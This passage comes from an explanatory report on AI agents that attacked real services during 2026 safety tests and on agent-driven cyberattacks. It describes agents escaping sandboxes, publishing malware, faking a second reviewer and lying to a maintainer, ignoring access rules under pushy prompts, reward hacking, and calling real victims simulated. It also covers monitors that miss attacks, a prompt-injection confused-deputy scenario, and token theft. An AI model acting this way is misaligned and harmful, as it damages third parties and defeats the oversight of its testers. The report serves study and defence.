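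Demir told Reuters that he did not realize he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts made him start to doubt his own conclusion. He settled his doubt by running the code in a sandbox. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes what seems to be the same test. The agent briefly had full control inside the tester's container, where it looked for GitHub credentials, but it recovered nothing and there is no evidence that it escaped the container. The maintainer closed the pull request.

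AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated that conclusion in October. It also admits that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded and that stopping it depended on alert people. That seems right. The attack on myNetwork failed because a student happened to look closely and trusted his own test over two confident strangers, and many open-source projects have nobody who checks that carefully.

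In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. In this case, however, an agent running on Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, rewrote the evidence and lied to the person who had found it. The difference may be that nobody confronted the agents in Anthropic's tests, whereas Demir's warning directly obstructed this agent's task.

### Accounts that later agents reused

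AISI's runs took place in isolated virtual machines, but the agents could all reach the same public websites. One agent posted messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. SC Media reports that agents also used a GitHub repository as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had used folder names in Artifactory. According to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories in another run.

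The sharing also happened between different companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly running on Mythos 5, since AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions by any third model. Sol used the token to investigate whether a machine in the simulated network was checking GitHub for updates. It also tried to recover accounts and get around request limits, and it registered with outside networking providers. AISI counted all this as one action.

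Sol's other unsanctioned action was to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code for software in the simulated network. The arrangement did not work, and there is no sign that any outside system contacted the server, but leaving attack code where strangers could reach it was still a risk.

GitHub stopped some of this activity. It suspended the account of an agent that had created several malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. After AISI contacted GitHub, the company confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service and helped remove what they had left behind.

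Reusing accounts makes it harder for a service to tell who it is dealing with. On myNetwork, one agent looked like two people who agreed with each other. With the shared token, agents built by two different companies could look like one user. Banning an account may not remove the agent behind it, and an account can keep causing trouble after the run that created it ends.

### Open by mistake, granted on purpose or broken open

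Anthropic stressed in July that its models had used an open path to the internet, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a zero-day to break out of isolation. Noticing that a connection works takes much less skill than finding a zero-day and using it to escape, so Anthropic's cases and AISI's are weaker evidence of what the models can do.

The attacks in AISI's test are stronger evidence of what agents will do with access. In Irregular's tests, the agents were falsely told that there was no internet, which gave them some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. The agents in AISI's test did not have that reason, because AISI had given them internet access and named the networks they were meant to attack. Some of them still targeted real people. A false statement about the internet may make such attacks more likely, but they can happen without one.

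In some of AISI's runs, staff mistakenly supplied the prompt for the older, easier range, which led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. Anthropic's research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, whose targets had gone offline, also faced an impossible task before their attacks. But AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even with the right instructions, so the wrong prompt cannot explain every case.

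The set-up made the attacks possible, but the choice of model also seems to have mattered a great deal. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for five other models. Willison, who was surprised that AISI ran these agents with no network restrictions, thinks that open internet access and disabled filters make the attacks "entirely unsurprising", but this doesn't account for the difference between models. The comparison is rough, since later agents could find what earlier ones had left, and the models may not have received the faulty prompt equally often.

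The different set-ups also need different fixes. An open path to the internet calls for better checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these rules, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access stops being useful once the agent finds a connection.

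AISI's problem resulted more from its decision to make open internet access standard in its cyber tests than from a mistake. Staff must now justify that access each time. AISI is also building controls that limit agents to particular parts of the network, and it planned to have METR review the incident independently.

Neither change would have been enough to contain OpenAI's agents, which made their own route to the internet. To contain agents like these, testers have to assume that the model will attack the sandbox itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape before the real evaluation starts. It asks them to supervise the attempt closely, preferably inside a second sandbox, and to tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

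## Why agents attack services without being told to

An instruction to stop and report is useful only if a model follows it when its task is going badly, and many agents in the July incidents kept going. Researchers have proposed several reasons. The operator's instructions may push an agent to succeed by any means, or the task may have no honest solution. Training may have rewarded shortcuts. The model may also convince itself that the target is fake or that the attack is permitted. Several of these reasons can apply to the same agent, so the most useful experiments change only one condition.

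Because hacking exercises already ask for a break-in, some researchers have given agents ordinary work instead.

### An office network with pushy instructions

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes an experiment of this kind from March 2026. Irregular, which also built the exercises in Anthropic's four cases, set up a working network for an invented company called MegaCorp and gave routine jobs there to agents based on publicly available models.

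In one scenario, a user asked who the next chief executive would be, and the answer was on a restricted page of the company's wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which could run code and use the internet. The analyst reported that only administrators could open the page. The lead agent rejected this answer and, in some runs, sent furious messages demanding a breakthrough. The analyst then read the wiki software's source code, found a secret key there and used it to pose as an administrator.

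Irregular stresses that its prompts never mentioned hacking or security. But the lead agent's prompt included the line "Do not take no for an answer!" and an instruction to have the analyst work around any obstacles. When the obstacle is an access rule, that instruction comes close to an order to break the rule. Irregular had also built the weakness into the wiki, and the page that refused access directed readers to a list of the software's past security flaws.

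In another scenario, an agent downloaded files to a backup server. Its prompt called downloads "highly urgent" and told it not to accept errors for any reason. When antivirus software blocked a file, the agent usually gave up. In one run, however, it found an administrator's password in a script, used it to turn off the antivirus software, and downloaded the file, which was malware.

In the last scenario, two agents wrote social media posts, and a user demanded a post containing a password. The agents mostly refused, but in some runs one persuaded the other to include the password, and they disguised it to get it past a filter for sensitive data.

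Irregular claims in its online summary that "No adversarial prompting was involved". That is true of the wiki scenario, but the user who wanted the password posted was malicious and falsely claimed that management had approved it, and the request to download malware came from a supposed intruder. In both of those cases, a person asked for the harmful result and the agents chose for themselves how to get around the defences.

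According to the summary, agents attacked in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but Irregular does not name the models or give the number of runs or any rates. Irregular attributes the attacks to the freedom to run any code, motivational instructions, error messages that tempt agents to attack, and agents encouraging each other. All four explanations are plausible, but Irregular reports no runs with calmer prompts or without the planted weaknesses, so the experiment shows only that such attacks can happen, not how much each factor contributes.

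### Thirty websites with a broken page

Agents attacked under much milder instructions in tests by the security company Truffle Security. Its *LLM Safety Tests* contains the data behind its blog post *Claude Tried to Hack 30 Companies. Nobody Asked It To.* The company built 30 mock websites modelled on those of real businesses such as Amazon, Boeing and Pfizer. It asked an agent to find an article on each site and gave it a single tool, which fetched web pages.

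The agent could not reach the article by ordinary browsing because the page that should have led to it always returned an error. The error message exposed a weakness in how the site handled database queries. An agent that exploited the weakness could read the hidden article, which contained a unique code. If the code appeared in the agent's answer, Truffle counted the run as an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted every site 30 times, for 1,800 runs in total.

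Truffle's description of the data does not give the success rates. Contra's *Protect Your Website*, a social media post about the experiment, says that Claude Opus hacked the database "70% of the time across 1,800 runs". But Opus accounted for only 900 of those runs, so the post is wrong about at least one of these numbers. The 70% is best treated as a rough sign that the attacks were common.

The experiment's design made an attack much more likely than it would be on a typical website. Truffle planted the weakness, revealed it in the error message and left no other way to get the article. But the agent could still have told the user that the page was broken. Nothing in the request suggested a hacking exercise, and a sample record shows the agent fetching a page from what looked like Amazon's real address. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that these models would exploit a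 weakness they could see, even without pressure from the prompt. It does not show how often an agent would encounter such a weakness.

### A place on the waiting list

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a smaller simulation, by the security company Aikido, with weaknesses that are more plausible on a real service. The simulation was based on an incident that ABC News reported in August. A man named Bird had asked his AI assistant to book a gym class and, when he was fourth on the waiting list, asked whether it could move him up. The assistant cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, and Bird moved to third.

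In Aikido's version, the gym's website stopped members booking more than a week ahead, but its API did not enforce the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 booked past the limit in nine of ten runs, in five of them after the user's first message. The API also did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it, and in two runs Claude used this to cancel another member's reservation.

Cancelling a stranger's reservation is more worrying than booking early because it takes something from someone else, though it happened much less often. A person who booked early because the system allowed it might not think they had broken a rule. Ten runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but here the user made an everyday request and the "attack" consisted of calls that the API accepted.

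### Tasks that no agent had solved

Truffle's agents had no legitimate way to finish, and many of OpenAI's may have been in a similar position. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, about 22%, had never been solved by any agent. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. The gap between 22% and 93% strongly suggests that agents mostly used the board because they were stuck, although an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and an agent that succeeds quickly has less time to cause trouble.

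These figures show which agents looked for help, but not what kind of help they looked for. Wijk and colleagues found that agents mainly looked for clues to the scoring. This fits OpenAI's figures, since an agent that cannot solve a task may still try to pass by fooling the test. Trying to fool the test is also more worrying than looking for the answers, because it suggests that the agents pursued the score more than the task it was supposed to measure.

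Anthropic tested the effect of being stuck more directly, using a method called resampling. It cut off the transcript of a real attack, changed something in the text before the cut, and had the model continue from there many times. Another model graded whether each continuation included the harmful action. In longer continuations, a Claude model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls, so no real service was involved.

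Resampling does not rely on the model's account of why it acted, which may be wrong or dishonest. Its main weakness is that the model starts partway through a transcript that may already contain bad behaviour, and may continue it. The edited evidence and invented results may also be less convincing than the originals.

Anthropic added an instruction for its internal research model, whose target had shut down before the model broke into a stranger's system. The instruction said the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. When the model resumed from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When it resumed from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

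This is good evidence that a way out can prevent an attack, especially if the agent has it early. The January case, in which the agent repeatedly tried to quit, also supports this. But being stuck cannot explain every attack, because Claude Mythos 5 decided early on to put malware on PyPI, while it still had other options.

### Explaining away the evidence

Anthropic also used resampling to test whether the agents attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. It found two failings in the models, "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on) and "recklessness" (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

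The clearest case of biased reasoning is the PyPI attack. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the agent's tools separately, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly recognized that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether the systems were real. When security companies' scanners installed its malware, it took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

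Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real people or systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the malware, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the time it published the malware, almost none did. The evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime, so it is hard to explain the change as the model honestly updating on what it had seen.

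The model's answers were inconsistent in other ways. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the concession, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these weak evidence because the tools can produce fabricated output.

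The resampling suggests that Mythos 5's conclusion that nothing was real was not the main reason it attacked. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

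When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the malware by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction.

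Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had recognized that its target was a real company, so extra proof made no difference, but cues about permission did. It went on to interact with the company's site in about 69% of continuations of the unedited transcript. When the site displayed a notice forbidding access, this fell to about 23%, and nearly all of that interaction was just reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Without such cues, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

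The research model had appeared to behave best because it stopped when it recognized a real company. But in reruns from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It would probably still have stopped eventually if its decisions from one action to the next are fairly independent, but Anthropic doesn't know whether they are. If not, it might have continued indefinitely.

### Running the scenarios again

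Resampling starts a model partway through a run it did not begin, so Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran models through them from the beginning. In one simulation, the agent had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malware or deceiving a person.

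A separate set of tasks involved software engineering, data work and running computer systems. None was a hacking exercise, but the agent could finish them only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
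| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the other models in the hacking exercise. The two newer models Anthropic compares with it, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs. Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than Mythos 5 to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do so. Mythos 5 was therefore not the only model that tried to get past a boundary, but it went much further once it was hacking.

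The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an automated auditor adjusted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour. A deeper problem is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

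AISI faced the same problem when it investigated Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project myNetwork. In August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its researchers then ran Mythos 5 and other models in simulated copies of the test and questioned them about what they were allowed to do.

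*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often described its victims as simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Anthropic studied a different incident, the PyPI case, and also found that Mythos 5 could recognize the harm and still go ahead.

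Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They argue that testers should count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model describes its environment as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that cannot reliably distinguish a simulation from the real world should not rely on the difference. Reasoning that describes the environment as a simulation can also mislead other software. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

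Anthropic published its assessment of the myNetwork attack on the same day as AISI, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they realized they were being tested.

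In AISI's reruns, the newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test. That belief may make a model more willing to attack, because it thinks the victims are fake, or less willing, because it thinks someone is judging its conduct. If the second effect explains much of the improvement, the newer models could attack more often when they connect to a real service and see no sign of a test.

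### Training that rewards shortcuts

Developers train the models behind AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a flawed task gives full marks for a shortcut, the model may learn to look for shortcuts, which is called reward hacking. An agent that has learned to do this might try to get around a service's access rules as it would a badly written test.

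OpenAI found that its model probed outside the limits of its tasks more often as training went on, as this explanation predicts. This finding is not conclusive, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may notice more ways around those limits.

Anthropic's evidence is stronger because Anthropic changed how a model was trained and compared the results. It built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack with an unsolvable task, a package store that had a route to the internet, and notes from other agents with instructions. None of the eight released models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Training for reward hacking can therefore make a model willing to attack in this way. But that version was an extreme case made for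 research, and the result does not prove that OpenAI's agents acted for the same reason.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records and found no single cause for the model's behaviour. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes, most often when the model concluded that the tests would not check for a violation. This reasoning did not become more common as training continued, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

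In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. The websites were in fact simulated. Many of these tasks were broken, with no intended solution available, and the model guessed passwords or made up data. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would help explain why an agent on the real internet kept finding reasons to think it was in a simulation.

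Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably also made matters worse. It trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded only accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version even though it did slightly worse on tests of alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend).

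The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of the model more of this kind of practice. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the copy's median fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. The experiment was small, but it suggests that developers can teach a model to give up when it should. Such training poses a commercial difficulty, because customers generally prefer an agent that keeps trying.

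### Faulty tests or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked under a "false belief" about what the exercise included (quoted in Willison, 2026). There is a reasonable case for this view, since a human contestant given the same misleading instructions might also have attacked something by mistake.

After the resampling, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the models were misaligned. This view is more convincing, partly because it is less comfortable for the company. If a false belief had caused the PyPI attack, strong evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks, and it did not. A false belief explains Opus 4.7's behavior somewhat better, since that model did seem to think it had permission. But it had hardly considered whether it did, and whenever Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, it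 said that nobody had.

Anthropic says, plausibly, that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The models can still be blamed, because the open connection let their attacks reach real victims but their own behaviour explains why they attacked at all. Anthropic also has an interest in stressing that its newer models are better, and its evidence for this is weaker because it comes from simulations that the models may have recognized as such.

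The other argument for blaming the tests, made by Willison, is that such attacks are unsurprising when the filters are off. Anthropic checked three of its cases and found that the cyber classifiers that filter its public models would have stopped every run almost immediately, because the instructions plainly described a hacking exercise. Judging by the agents' actions alone, the classifiers would still have flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript.

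The missing filters explain why nothing interrupted the attacks. But turning a filter off does not change what a model is inclined to do, and it cannot explain why Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer to support its own malicious code. The missing filters are a better reason to criticise the testers, who should have expected some model to misbehave, than to defend the models that did.

### What carries over to ordinary use

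Anthropic believes that behaviour this severe is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's results give this some support. Its models probed outside their limits much less in its product harness than in its test harness. A rate measured in a cyber evaluation is therefore a poor predictor of how often a customer's coding agent will attack a service.

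The inclination to get past an obstacle seems to carry over across different tasks. Truffle's agents were looking for articles, and Aikido's was booking a gym class. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the agents were doing software and data work, and most of the models tried to cross a boundary in at least a quarter of runs. Irregular cites two cases outside its experiment. In February 2026, an authentication barrier blocked a coding agent from stopping a web server, so it found another way to gain full control of the machine. Another model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. The evidence for the first case is a Reddit post, but both cases resemble the experiments.

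Ordinary deployments also share many of the conditions that led to trouble in the tests. Agents often have a general tool for running code, instructions to finish without asking for help, and tasks that turn out to be impossible. They are less likely to have a filter that blocks every hacking attempt, since a filter designed for obvious attacks may miss an agent reading someone else's file with a password it found.

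Some products check an agent's actions one at a time. In the optional auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a filter can refuse an action and let the agent try something else. Anthropic found that the filter would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack and 55% of Opus 4.7's in its attack, but only 7% of the research model's. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action. These results suggest that such filters would prevent some attacks and miss others, and a service's operator can't tell whether the agents that call it have one.

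A service can control what it tells an agent when it refuses a request, but results differ on how much this helps. The notice forbidding access stopped most of Opus 4.7's attacks, but Irregular's analyst agent responded to a refusal by looking for a way around it. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the notice made clear that the agent had no permission, while the wiki's page also pointed to past security flaws. But the analyst had a manager that would not accept failure, so a clearer notice might not have stopped it.

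## Agents taken over or directed by human attackers

In Irregular's experiment, an agent acting as a manager refused to accept failure and pushed another agent into an attack, but a person can do the same. An attacker can hijack somebody else's agent by feeding it instructions or stealing its access token, and so gain permissions that a service has already granted. An attacker can also run an agent and tell it what to break into, which provides speed and cheap labour. By late 2026 some attackers were doing both at once.

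### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

A language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's question and the results of its tool calls as one stream of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's words more weight, but a model can still treat a tool's result as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in text that the agent will read.

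Suppose the company widens the token's scope so that the product manager's agent can export bug reports and reply to customers as well as read reports. A stranger then files a report with instructions for any agent reading it to export the other reports and send them to the stranger in a reply. A susceptible agent would obey, using the manager's token. The tracking service would carry out both actions because the token is valid and its scope covers them.

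Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy", because a program with authority acts for somebody who has none. The service could check whether the agent was allowed to export reports, but not whether the manager wanted the export.

In this example, the instruction is in the tracking service's own database, so after the theft its staff could find the text and work out which other customers' agents had read it. They would not have this evidence if the instruction had reached the agent through an email or a web page.

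In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, the FBI says, among other things, that attackers can hide prompts in the emails, invoices and customer tickets that a company's AI tools read. It advises companies to prevent any system that reads such material from making payments, modifying records or changing settings without a person's approval. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

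That rule would stop a good deal of fraud and sabotage, but it is weaker against theft, because an agent that can read private records and send messages can leak the records without modifying them.

The FBI says attackers can use hidden prompts but gives no example of an attack. During AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote an injection that went beyond a laboratory demonstration, because it targeted the coding agent of a real developer who had no part in the test. AISI found no evidence that the injection did any harm.

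It is hard to say how often injections succeed against real services, because the logs may show only the customer's own agent doing things it was permitted to do, which leaves the victim with nothing to report. Token theft tends to leave better evidence, since the logs can show where the thief connected from when using the token.

### The tokens of the Drift chat agent

The best-documented theft of agent tokens took place in August 2025 and involved Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. OAuth is a common scheme in which a user approves an application once and the application receives tokens to act on the user's account. The application never receives the user's password, but anyone who holds its tokens can do whatever the user approved.

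A group that Google calls UNC6395 stole these tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), the group also took refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief with refresh tokens can keep getting in long after the stolen access tokens expire.

Google reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the group used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records taken. The group mainly wanted credentials for other services, such as keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data company Snowflake. Support cases can contain such credentials because people sometimes paste in a password or key when asking for help.

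Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, and CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number of victims in the hundreds. A single supplier held tokens for all of these companies, so the thieves did not have to break into each one separately.

Salesforce received requests with valid tokens, from an application that its customers had approved, for records that the application was allowed to read. The thieves did not have to guess a password, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. They used the chat agent's tokens without going through the agent, so no safeguard in the model or its harness could block the requests. As far as the published accounts show, this was a conventional data theft by people with scripts, who used access that had been granted to the agent.

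The requests were still unusual for Drift, because a chat agent mostly needs records about the people it is talking to, and the attackers exported records in bulk. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes them exporting the data first and searching it afterwards. Salesforce could therefore see the export, but not the search for passwords that would have made its purpose obvious. The attackers also deleted their query jobs to make the theft harder to notice, although Google says the deletions left the logs intact.

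Salesforce was better placed than any of its customers to spot the theft, because it could in principle see the same application reading more data than usual from hundreds of companies within ten days. Each customer could see only the increase in its own account. On 20 August, Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled all of Drift's tokens.

Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the thieves also targeted the tokens that connected Drift to services other than Salesforce, including email. Google advised customers to treat all of these tokens as compromised.

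### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

A month after the Drift thefts, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. It published its findings in November 2025 as *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

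The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report on the campaign. The group tricked Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, or to decide which data to take. The percentage measures labour, and it probably understates how much the people mattered, because choosing a target takes little time but determines who is harmed.

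Claude accessed its hacking tools through Model Context Protocol servers, which let it run commands on remote machines, control a web browser and analyse code. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the attackers' work was largely connecting them.

The attackers used these tool servers to reach their victims. The victims never received a tool call, only the web requests, logins and database queries that the tools produced. MCP's rules on tokens and user approval could not protect them, because the attackers controlled both the client and the server.

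Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may also have helped the targets a little, since trying a credential that does not work produces a failed login, which a service can record. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so such mistakes are not a reliable protection for services in late 2026.

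The campaign came to light because Anthropic could read what the attackers asked Claude to do, evidence that a service under attack lacks. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and notified the affected organizations. However, it is also the source for nearly everything known about the campaign, and it did not name the victims, so outsiders can check very little of what it reported.

### Attack agents that anyone can download

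A developer can catch attackers this way only if they use its model through its own service. Many of the attackers in autumn 2026 instead used what security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, which are harnesses that connect a model to hacking tools. Most of these frameworks were built for security professionals to test networks with the owner's permission.

The best-known example is ARTEX, an autonomous penetration testing framework. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that a developer released it free in July for authorized testing, and that criminals and spies were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, though some may belong to legitimate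 testers.

A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language, and a group of specialized agents works towards it with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own. It can connect to American models such as Claude and GPT, but in the copies researchers examined, attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models with few visible safeguards.

The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also describes an attack on customers of a ConnectWise backup service through which the attackers could have reached more than 2,250 further customer accounts, though they may have stolen from fewer. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

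The European Commission has also confirmed an attack, which it detected on 22 October and which disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline itself as a precaution, so the attackers may not have caused all of the disruption directly. It said the attackers used an AI tool but would not name it. *Politico* identified the tool as ARTEX, attributing the identification to the EU's cybersecurity team.

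States use the same software as criminals. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the software, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea. The groups used it to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes agent-run attacks as having crossed "a significant threshold". Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had seen a framework turn software flaws into working attacks on its own during real operations.

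Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

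On 3 November, the same agency had warned mainly about the future. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses without using the new ones. Victims may also have reported many of the autumn's attacks in the three weeks between the statements.

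The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) agrees that the frameworks add speed and scale to known techniques. CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI warned in December that AI-enabled campaigns had hit organizations worldwide since at least October. Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify the government bodies targeted or the people responsible.

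Two US agencies, one British agency and two large technology companies have reported these attacks, so there is little doubt that they are happening. The evidence on how many there have been is much weaker. CISA gives no count, and the NCSC reports a "marked rise" with no published figure to compare it with. Some of the increase may also come from better recognition, since investigators who have read about ARTEX know what to look for.

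Even familiar techniques can be a new problem for a small service. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine an obscure company's forgotten subdomains and old APIs as carefully as skilled humans examined those valuable targets. Roth's argument is persuasive, and the FBI's November notice supports it by describing ARTEX as especially good at exploiting supplier portals, old services and other systems that their owners neglect.

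### Telling a hijacked agent from an attacker's own

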